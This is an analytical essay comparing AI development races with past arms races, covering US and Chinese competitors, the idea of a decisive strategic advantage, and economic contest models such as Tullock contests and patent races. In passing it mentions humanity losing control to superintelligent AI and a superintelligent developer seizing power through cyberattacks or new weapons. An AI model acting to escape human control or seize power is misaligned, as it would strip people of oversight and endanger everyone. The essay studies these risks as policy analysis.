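# Are AI development races more intense than past arms races? Decisive advantage, returns to investment and the historical comparison

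## The AI race and the argument that it is unusually intense

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies compete for customers, revenue and investment, while governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. Some writers expect this race to be more intense than any previous arms race, because the winner might gain a lead no rival could undo, and because each advance in AI may speed up the next. Others think the prize is much smaller, or that "race" is the wrong word.

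### The competitors

American companies build most of the strongest AI models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest sources of AI innovation. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also compete with them. Their Chinese challengers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 percent in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to hold part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal expects they will never catch up if the cost of building models stays enormous and AI begins to improve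 itself.

The US government mostly leaves AI development to companies. Segal points out that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet, whereas private firms now far outspend the government on AI. This breaks with earlier arms races, in which the state ordered, paid for and owned the weapons. The Chinese government is more directly involved. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, reports in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that the Chinese government steers money towards the industries it favours, and calls some of the country's AI projects "ostensibly private". China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to get civilian technology to its armed forces faster.

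The race between companies and the race between states have different stakes. A company that comes second loses market share and perhaps its investors' money, but it has the same legal protection as the winner. States have no higher authority to protect them in this way. This also matters for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government can sometimes use regulation to stop its companies from dropping one precaution after another, but that this is much harder to do between sovereign states.

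The contest between states and the contest between companies are still connected. Michael Kuiken, a member of the USCC, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on advanced AI, and that the way to do it was through contracts with AI companies. The companies cite the contest between states when they argue about domestic law. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group who defended a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation as "important in the race against China".

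In September 2026 leading AI developers and the US government disagreed about whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the call two days later, as *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. He argued that China would gain most from a slowdown. Vice President Vance suspected the companies of a "Trojan horse", a bid for rules that would suit themselves. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, that regulation could only help the large developers, which can afford the lawyers and safety teams. If so, even a request to slow down is a way to compete for markets. Still, three commercial rivals asked for a slower pace and a government refused, which is hard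 to reconcile with the idea that everyone is in a single race for the same reasons.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is far more capable than people in almost every cognitive domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

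Writers on policy often blur these terms. The USCC defines AGI as AI that equals or betters people across all cognitive domains, but then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) focuses on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case of a decisive military advantage. If transformative AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage. Anyone who argues that reaching AGI is urgent because superintelligence would be powerful therefore also needs to show that the first AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

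Many do take that step, expecting an "intelligence explosion" in which AI does AI research, produces better AI, and so speeds up the research again. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

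An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power in response to one another. The race between AI companies is clearly not one. The race between states fits the definition only partly, because AI also has many non-military uses and it is somewhat doubtful that the states are responding to one another. Calling it an arms race is therefore partly a forecast. Rendall and colleagues do not find China talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted the story of a race to superintelligence almost on their own. American conduct has also been inconsistent, as Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls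 and let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

A security dilemma could make that forecast come true. In a security dilemma, one state takes measures to defend itself, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. AI lends itself to this because a government can count a rival's missiles and aircraft but has only imprecise tests of its AI capability, so a cautious planner will guess high. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can itself create the dilemma, because each government reads the other's investment as proof that the race is real. If they are right, two states could race hard even if neither set out to dominate the other.

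### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting unusual intensity runs as follows.

1. The winner of the AI race may gain a decisive advantage: a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals.
2. Investment in AI pays increasing returns: doubling the input more than doubles the output.
3. A larger prize and higher returns make rivals compete harder. They spend more, hurry more and give up more in order to win.
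4. Past arms races had these features weakly or not at all.

Therefore AI races will be more intense than past arms races.

The first premise is much stronger than the claim that moving first brings an advantage. A first-mover advantage may be small and may disappear within a year, while a decisive advantage would end the contest. A decisive advantage also means different things for companies and states, since a company that wanted to impose its will on *all* rivals would have to overcome governments, including its own. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised this difficulty in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. He thought it significantly more likely that a state would seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than that such a firm could start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Segal is less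 sure that governments would remain more powerful. He writes that a developer with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or invent new weapons to seize power.

People usually support the second premise by appealing to an intelligence explosion. If AI does AI research, money spent on AI today buys a better researcher as well as a better product, and a small lead might grow without further effort from the leader's human staff. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

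The third premise is about behaviour, whereas the first two are about technology, and behaviour depends on belief. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage will race as hard as one that rightly expects it, at least until events correct the mistake. The race could therefore be intense for some years even if the first two premises are false. For the same reason, public statements by people in power are evidence of how large the competitors think the prize is, but they are very weak evidence of its actual size.

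The fourth premise is a claim about history, and nuclear weapons are the obvious challenge to it because they also seemed to offer a decisive advantage to whoever got them first. Some of those who think AI is exceptional themselves compare it to nuclear weapons.

### Who has made the case

Writers have mostly made the argument in parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the first premise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the prize a "decisive strategic advantage" and asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to gain it.

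Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to making the full argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He holds that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of only months could be enough. He contrasts superintelligence with hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft, where a country can fall behind and compensate elsewhere. The only precedent he accepts is the atomic bomb. He also insists that China can compete, by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Close competition is part of the argument because a leader who is far ahead has less reason to hurry.

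In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They write that a state with a strategic monopoly on AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both works to describe the view that powerful AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage.

The first of the USCC's recommendations to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top-priority rating for the supplies they need. The commissioners wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour and gain economic benefits far into the century. This is a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner's,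 because tipping the balance of power falls well short of being able to dictate to everyone. The commissioners applied it to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as to AI.

Most official statements are similar. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Arbel and Tokson quote, declared a race for "global dominance" and said the winner would gain "broad economic and military benefits" and the power to set standards. It compared the contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining lasting control over the Soviet Union. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, said the country must win to remain the leading economic and military power, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that if the United States falls behind China on AI,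 it will fall behind everywhere.

In July 2026, Trump told CNBC that whoever is number one in AI is "going to really win the race", as IANS reported in *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network. He did not say what the winner would gain or for how long, so the slogan is equally consistent with a decisive advantage and a temporary one.

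Some of the other statements are more telling because they concern what rivals will give up to win, which is part of competitive intensity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Both senior officials have treated caution as something the country may have to give up.

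### Who rejects it

One group of critics rejects the first premise, that the race can be won in the sense the argument requires. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that the only ways to win a lasting military victory would be to conquer the rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission.

Others say that capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, relay the argument that returns to computing power and data are diminishing, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. If so, that would cast doubt on the second premise as well as the first. They leave open the possibility that AI that improves its own algorithms could avoid these diminishing returns.

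A third objection is that competitors have different incentives in a race that everyone can lose. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Two are familiar from past arms races, namely that a rival may overtake and that the race may start a war. The third, which they consider new, is that humanity may lose control to the AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, if the racers' own assumptions hold, the race is extremely dangerous to the states that run it. Winning is worth less if it may destroy the winner, so a competitor who understood this would have less reason to hurry. Still, Rendall and colleagues fear that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive even responsible competitors to cut corners.

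## What makes a contest intense: the prize, the returns to effort and the rivals

The third premise of the argument for unusual intensity is that a larger prize and higher returns make rivals compete harder. Economists have studied this since the 1960s with models of contests, in which rivals try to improve their chance of winning by spending resources they cannot get back. The models support the premise, provided that the rivals are closely matched and "returns" means something different from what most writers on AI mean by it.

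### Five yardsticks

Competitive intensity is how much rivals spend, hurry and sacrifice to beat one another. Races differ too much for a single measure, so a comparison needs several.

1. **Effort as a share of national output.** This measures the burden on a society, and allows a comparison between countries and centuries of very different wealth.
2. **Growth of effort.** A young race may still be small while its spending multiplies every few years.
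3. **Effort as a share of the prize.** The prize (V) is the difference in value between winning and losing, as the competitor sees it. Rivals who use up most of V in fighting over it are competing fiercely even if the sums are small.
4. **Precautions given up.** Rivals may skip tests, remove safeguards or accept dangers to their own people. None of this shows up in a budget.
5. **Reaction.** This is how much one side's effort changes when the other side's does. Two countries that would have built the same weapons anyway are not racing, however much they spend.

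The yardsticks can rank the same contests differently. Two companies may spend the whole value of a small market trying to win it, yet spend too little for anyone else to notice. A government that believes it is competing for control of the world might strain its economy to the limit and still spend only a small fraction of what it thinks the prize is worth. The third yardstick is the hardest to apply because V is what the competitors believe the prize is worth.

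### The Tullock contest

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who was thinking about lobbyists competing for a political favour. Each of n rivals chooses an amount of effort x. Rival i then wins the whole prize with probability

x_i^k / Σx_j^k

where the sum runs over all the rivals. The contest exponent, k, sets how strongly a competitor's share of total effort affects its chance of winning. At k = 0 effort makes no difference. At k = 1 the contest is a lottery in which every unit of effort buys one ticket, so a rival who spends twice as much as its only opponent wins two times in three. At k = 2 the same rival wins four times in five.

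This formula has a good justification, though there are many other ways to turn effort into a chance of winning. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that only this formula meets a short list of conditions. More effort must raise a rival's own chance of winning and lower the others' chances, the rivals' names must not matter, and the result must be the same whether effort is counted in dollars or cents. Corchón finds a further condition debatable, which is that removing a third rival leaves the relative chances of the other two unchanged. In a sports league, for instance, removing a weak team that regularly beats one of the favourites could change which favourite takes the title.

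The equilibrium takes a few lines to derive. If effort costs one unit per unit, rival i expects to gain V · x_i^k / Σx_j^k − x_i. It should keep adding effort until the last unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize:

kV · x_i^(k−1) · (Σx_j^k − x_i^k) / (Σx_j^k)² = 1

Now suppose that all n rivals are identical and choose the same x. The sum becomes n·x^k, the bracket becomes (n−1)·x^k, and nearly all the powers of x cancel, which leaves kV(n−1) / (n²x) = 1. Therefore

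x = kV(n−1) / n²

This level of effort is a Nash equilibrium because no rival can do better by changing only its own effort. The table shows this level for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | k | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |

Effort rises in proportion to both V and k, which is the simplest form of the third premise. At k = 2, two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, so on average neither gains from competing.

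A third rival makes each competitor spend a little less, because its chance of winning is smaller, but total spending rises. If k = 1, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of rivals grows. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when rivals also share a danger, adding AI companies can strengthen each one's incentive to hurry.

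On the fifth yardstick, the model implies that two states could be in a hard contest and show little visible reaction to each other's budgets. With k = 1 and V = 100, the best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend 10√y − y. That is 21 against a rival spending 9, 25 against 25, 21 against 49, and nothing against 100. As Corchón notes, the best reply neither steadily rises nor steadily falls as the rival spends more. The best-reply curve is flat at the equilibrium, so a small increase by one side provokes almost no response from the other. A government that overestimates its rival's effort would spend less than the equilibrium amount, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from a security dilemma.

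The same formula can give a rival's share of a prize as well as a chance of winning it, which is useful because a company rarely wins or loses a whole market. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use it in *Racing to Ruin* to divide profits between two firms developing a dangerous technology. A competitor who cares only about the average result values half the prize for certain the same as an even chance of all of it. Real people treat the two differently, as the laboratory results below show.

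### When the higher bidder nearly always wins

The formula for two rivals fails when k is above 2. At k = 3, each would spend 75, or 150 in all, for a prize of 100, so either would do better by spending nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other can win with a tiny effort, which makes it worth competing again for the first, so no fixed level of effort is stable.

*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994), whose R is k here, shows that the rivals instead randomise their spending, as a poker player randomises bluffs, so that neither can exploit the other's predictability. Total spending may exceed the prize on a particular occasion, but never on average.

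Baye and colleagues' corrected solution changed the reading of some earlier experiments. In 1989, Millner and Pratt ran contests for a prize of eight dollars. At k = 1 they expected each person to spend 2 dollars and observed 2.24. At k = 3 the faulty formula led them to expect 6 dollars, and they observed 3.34. Total spending at k = 3 was 84 per cent of the prize, roughly what the corrected solution implied. It had looked like a large failure of the theory because the faulty formula predicted 150 per cent.

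*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) works out the random bids in more detail. For a prize of 100 and k = 3, each rival spends about 60 with a probability of 79 per cent, about 14 with a probability of 14 per cent, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. Neither rival ever spends 40, because such a "halfhearted" effort is too small to beat an opponent who spends heavily and larger than necessary against one who spends little. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. In 63 per cent of contests both spend about 60, and their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize.

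As k goes to infinity, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win and everyone pays what they bid. With two equal rivals, each bids a random sum between 0 and V, with every sum equally likely, and their total spending again averages V. *The incidence of overdissipation* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1999) calculates that total spending exceeds the prize in half of these auctions when there are two bidders, and in 44 per cent when there are very many.

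So the exponent k has a limited effect. Raising k from 1 to 2 doubles what two equal rivals spend, but raising it from 2 to 20 does not change their average spending. With more rivals, spending reaches its ceiling at a lower k, given by n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three rivals. Above that k, only a larger prize can raise average spending. If AI races are far more intense than earlier races that already had a high k, most of the difference must therefore come from the prize, V.

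### Two things called returns

Writers on AI usually use "increasing returns" to mean returns in technical output. In a contest, the output that matters is the chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare contest functions to the production functions economists use for factories, except that contest functions produce probabilities of winning and losing instead of goods. Baye and colleagues loosely call any k above 1 "increasing returns", but they mean returns to aggressive bidding, which depend on both technology and the rules of the contest.

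The two are easy to separate. Suppose a competitor's capability grows as spending^a, and its chance of winning depends on capability^m. A competitor that spends x then has capability x^a, which enters the contest as x^(a×m), so

k = a × m

The exponent a describes the technology's returns to spending, which are increasing if a is above 1 and diminishing if a is below 1. The exponent m describes how much a lead in capability affects who wins.

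When a = 0.5 and m = 4, returns to spending diminish sharply, and doubling the budget improves capability by only 41 per cent. But a rival with 41 per cent more capability wins four times in five. Here k = 2, and two equal rivals each spend half the value of the prize, so together they spend all of it. When a = 1.5 and m = 0.5, doubling the budget nearly triples capability, as it might in an industry with very large economies of scale, but even a large lead leaves the result in doubt. Here k = 0.75, and each rival spends less than 19 per cent of the value of the prize.

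Increasing returns to investment are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fierce race. Even if each new AI model costs far more than the last for a smaller improvement, the race may still be fierce, because its intensity also depends on m, which may be high for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Customers may all switch to the best model even if it is only slightly better, or a weapon may be useless until it can get past the defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive is mostly about m, while his claim that the leader could then dictate to everyone is about V. The two exponents may not be fully independent in AI, since a small lead could become a large one if progress in research speeds up further research.

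### Unequal rivals

So far the rivals have been identical. Suppose instead that k = 1 and one rival's spending is h times as productive as the other's, because it has better chips or better researchers. Its chance of winning is h·x₁ / (h·x₁ + x₂). Solving for both best choices gives a surprising answer, in which the stronger and the weaker rival spend the same:

x₁ = x₂ = hV / (1+h)²

With V = 100, each side spends 25 when h = 1, 18.75 when h = 3 and 8.3 when h = 10. Both sides cut back as h rises, the weaker because its money achieves little and the stronger because it does not need to spend more. With a tenfold advantage, the stronger side wins ten times in eleven, and the two sides together spend less than 17 per cent of the value of the prize, compared with 50 per cent when they are equal.

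Discouragement gets stronger as k rises. If one side is 50 per cent more productive than the other, both spend less than equal rivals would at the same k: 4 per cent less when k = 1 and about 9 per cent less when k = 1.5. The conditions that make a close race intense therefore also make it easier for a race to die down once one side is ahead.

Rivals may also differ in how much they want to win. If one side values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, again with k = 1, Corchón's formulas give efforts of 22.2 and 11.1. The total is 33.3, compared with 50 when both value the prize at 100. This bears on the doubt about whether China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If only one government believes in a decisive advantage, the race should be a good deal milder than if both do. That government would also spend slightly less than it would against a rival that shared its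 belief, provided it knows that the other side cares less.

Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies competitors who overestimate how much their own effort counts. In a contest between two equally capable rivals, overconfidence on either side lowers the effort of both, because the overconfident rival acts as though it were already ahead. With more than two rivals, overconfidence can raise effort, and total spending can exceed the prize. In the 2025 revision, effort falls once the factor by which rivals overestimate their own effort exceeds n − 1, where n is the number of rivals. Suppose there are five rivals, k = 1, and each thinks its effort counts for four times as much as it does. For a prize of 100, each then spends 25 instead of 16, for a total of 125. Overconfident founders and investors could therefore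 make a contest among many companies wasteful, though the same overconfidence in two governments would slightly reduce the effort each puts into competing with the other.

### Races with a leader and a laggard

In a Tullock contest, competitors choose how much effort to make only once, whereas a race goes on for years and the competitors can see who is ahead. Economists have mostly studied this kind of competition in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the market.

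In the earliest models of patent races, such as Glenn Loury's from 1979, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on its current effort, not on anything it did before. The firms therefore compete vigorously until one of them happens to succeed. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that no firm can ever pull ahead in such a model. When they let experience accumulate, they got a very different result.

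In their first example, a firm's chance of discovery grows with the total time it has spent on research. One of two firms starts slightly earlier, and the market is worth enough to repay only one firm's research. If both carried on, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the other does, and the late starter would then have to quit at a loss. The late starter foresees this and never enters. An arbitrarily small head start is therefore enough to end the competition, even though the late starter might have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery as the leader.

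The possibility of leapfrogging, where a follower becomes the favourite, keeps firms competing. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may pass through stages, so a lucky firm can finish the first stage before a more experienced one. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

In their model of the second case, two firms each need to accumulate a fixed number of units of knowledge. In each period a firm can stand still, advance by one unit, or advance by two at more than double the cost. It sees what its rival did only in the next period. When the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both advance by two. If one is a single unit ahead, the follower randomises between quitting and advancing by two, and the leader between advancing by one and by two. When the gap is two units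 or more, the follower quits and the leader slows to the pace of a monopolist.

Here, a larger prize makes firms that are level compete at full speed over a longer stretch of the race, but it makes no difference once the gap has reached two units. This is an important exception to the third premise, because a larger prize will not bring a laggard back into the race if it has no prospect of overtaking.

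Later models are less abrupt. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its conduct only in the first stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about technical progress and finds that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower draws level.

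In all these models except Loury's, a race is more intense when the rivals are close. The models differ on how far behind a follower must be before it gives up, which depends on how likely it is to leapfrog the leader. A delay in learning what rivals are doing encourages a follower to continue, and AI capabilities are hard for outsiders to judge. A follower in AI may therefore have more reason to stay in the race than a follower in a naval race, who can count the leader's battleships.

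Experiments with people support part of this. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people run 470 races based on the step-by-step model. Two players raced to 16 points for a prize of 20 units of experimental money. In each round they chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both invested, each got a bonus point. Average effort was about 1.7 when the players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

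The order was as predicted, but followers did not give up as expected. In equilibrium, a follower two points behind invests nothing and the leader drops to an effort of 1, yet the players kept competing well beyond that gap, perhaps partly because of the bonus. Kassab and Xie report that an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, by Daniel Zizzo in 2002, fit the theory less well, because leaders invested no more than followers. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and others, in which stiffer competition led firms that were level to invest more and those behind to invest less. Falling behind does seem to discourage people, but less than the theory predicts.

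### Laboratory contests

In simpler experiments, people tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount. Each participant receives a sum of money and can spend any part of it on a chance of winning a prize. The chance of winning is proportional to spending, so k = 1. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found that people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent, and the significant results ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. In some experiments participants lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by spending nothing.

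The excess depends heavily on the number of rivals. Sheremeta cites a study by Wooyoung Lim and others in which people spent 30 per cent more than the theory predicts against one rival, 61 per cent more in groups of four, and 230 per cent more in groups of nine. These percentages imply that each person spent about a third of the prize whatever the size of the group, although the theory predicts that each person spends less as the number of rivals grows. Together, the groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth. This is a reason to expect more waste in a race between many companies than in one between two states.

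How much money contestants have also affects how much they spend. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. Those who had received 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who had received 40 spent 21.0, though both groups could easily afford the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta also fitted a straight line across the 30 studies and found that larger budgets went with more overspending. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same data with a different statistical model. They found that overspending first rises with the budget and then falls, according to the summary in Chowdhury and Marini (2024).

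Overspending is partly due to error. A confused person picks an amount roughly at random, and if the budget is large, most of the available amounts are too high. This would explain the effect of the budget and some of the effect of group size. Sheremeta argues that wrong guesses about rivals cannot explain overspending, because the best reply to a rival who spends either more or less than the equilibrium amount is to spend less than that amount.

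Many people also like to beat their rivals for its own sake, which adds to V in the model. At the end of another of Sheremeta's experiments, participants could bid for a prize of zero, knowing that they would have to pay their bids. More than 40 per cent bid something, though some may have done so only because the experimenter asked them to. Those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to bid more for the real one, but the correlation was modest (0.31). In a study by Shakun Mago and others, two thirds of the participants behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals as well as about how much they earned.

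Small changes to the setting reduce overspending. People spend less when they earned their budget than when the experimenter gave it to them. They come closer to the equilibrium when effort wins them a share of the prize rather than a chance at all of it, which suggests that competitors who expect to divide a market will overspend less than those who expect one winner. When two rivals can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing.

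The 72 per cent figure may not apply to AI companies or governments, because the participants played for small sums and had little time to learn. Sheremeta also reports that average effort is close to the theoretical prediction in rank-order tournaments, another kind of experiment, which economists use to study promotion at work. But the experiments undermine the assumption that rivals will stop when competing costs more than winning is worth.

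### What the theory leaves out

The Tullock formula does not include a budget limit. If two governments each valued victory at ten years of national output, then at k = 1 each should spend two and a half years' output on the race, which is impossible. Once a government has reached its budget limit, a larger prize or a higher exponent cannot raise its spending. The extra pressure would probably show up in the fourth yardstick, since giving up a precaution costs no money and may even save some. A very large prize could therefore make a race more reckless without making it more expensive. Companies face a different limit, because how much they can spend depends on what investors believe.

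The model already partly accounts for fear. Suppose winning brings a gain W and losing brings a loss L. A rival then expects p·W − (1−p)·L − x, where p is its chance of winning. This equals p·(W+L) − L − x, so the rival behaves as if the prize were W + L. If winning brings a gain of 20 and losing brings a loss of 80, it behaves as it would for a prize of 100. With two such rivals and k = 2, each spends 50, even though winning would bring a gain of only 20. States that don't want to dominate anyone can therefore race as hard as states that do, if each is sufficiently afraid of the other.

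The model doesn't allow for fear growing during the race. It holds V fixed, which is why overestimating a rival's effort leads to lower spending. But a government that sees its rival build more than expected may also conclude that the rival is more hostile and that losing would be worse. Suppose a rival spends 49, with k = 1. If V stays at 100, the best reply is to spend 21. If alarm doubles V to 200, the best reply is about 50. A security dilemma needs this second step, in which effort changes what each side believes is at stake. The patent-race literature also offers little on what a frightened laggard does once research can no longer save it. A firm can leave the market, but a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy may turn to sabotage, war or negotiation.

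The basic model also treats all effort as waste, apart from its effect on who wins. Corchón's survey includes a version in which the prize grows with total effort. In the simplest case, with k = 1, this amounts to each rival getting back a fraction b of whatever it spends, and equilibrium effort becomes

x = V(n−1) / (n²(1−b))

With two rivals and a prize V of 100, each spends 25 if b, the share of spending that pays for itself, is zero, 50 if it is half, and 125 if it is four fifths. In the last case the two together spend two and a half times the prize, but the net cost to each is still only 25. A data centre can earn money from paying customers while its owner trains the next model, whereas a battleship earns nothing. Comparing gross spending in the two races would therefore overstate the intensity of the AI race by the amount of investment that would have been worth making without any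 rival.

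## Decisive advantage: what it means and whether AI could provide it

Some argue that the AI race is unusually intense because the winner may gain a decisive advantage over every rival. The main ways AI might provide one are economic growth, new weapons and cyber attacks, but some rivals have nuclear weapons, which are an obstacle to all three.

### What counts as decisive

Nick Bostrom defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability, so a state that could dominate the world but chose not to would qualify, as would a state that had the ability for only a year. The latter could keep its position by disarming its rivals during that year, but might lose it if it waited.

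People often mistake weaker kinds of lead for a decisive one. A first-mover advantage is any gain from being first, such as earlier revenue or influence over technical standards. Market leadership means selling more than one's competitors, who can still undercut the leader or invent something better. A temporary monopoly may be only a head start, as the American monopoly on atomic bombs was from 1945 to 1949. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, ask when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. They warn that a government may overreact to a lead that will soon disappear or underestimate one that will last.

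Military superiority comes closest to a decisive advantage but still falls short. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, a vastly larger economy and far better conventional forces. Yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and depose its government, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States has not even managed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

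Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. In a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of "robust military superiority" and Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". He treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. That seems hasty in Amodei's case, because Amodei also proposes that democracies share the benefits of AI with other countries in exchange for their support, and a country that could dictate to everyone would not need to bargain for support.

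### Four claims about racing for it

Mateusz separates four claims that usually travel together in arguments for an American AI project.

1. Some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive advantage.
2. Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage.
3. The United States can develop the technology from its present position, soon enough to justify the investment.
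4. Trying to develop it is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if other countries react with hostility.

Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the next. A technology may be possible in principle but a century away. The United States may be unable to win the race, even if winning would be desirable. And even if it could win, winning may be undesirable, because control of such a technology could concentrate power in a small group and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

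The last claim does not follow easily from the others because other countries react. Suppose the United States values its own success at 100 and a Chinese success at −100. If nobody reacts, an American project with a 60 per cent chance of success and no other effects is worth 60. Now suppose China responds with its own project, leaving a 50 per cent chance that the United States wins, a 40 per cent chance that China wins, and a 10 per cent chance of a war that the United States values at −500. The American project is now worth 50 − 40 − 50 = −40.

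Advocates of racing usually reply that China would race anyway, which would make holding back risky too. If China would succeed 70 per cent of the time when the United States held back, holding back is worth −70 and racing is less bad. Much of the disagreement is about what China would do if the United States did not race. Mateusz found that the Chinese government was interested mostly in particular applications of AI, which it treated as one major priority among many.

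Only two claims are relevant to whether the prize is real: that a decisive advantage is possible and that someone could soon achieve it. Both apply to China as much as to the United States.

### Strong states that failed and small forces that won

A large lead in power has not always led to control. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political result it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, because the United States did remove Saddam Hussein and his party never regained power. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, though, the side the United States had fought for years ended up governing the country.

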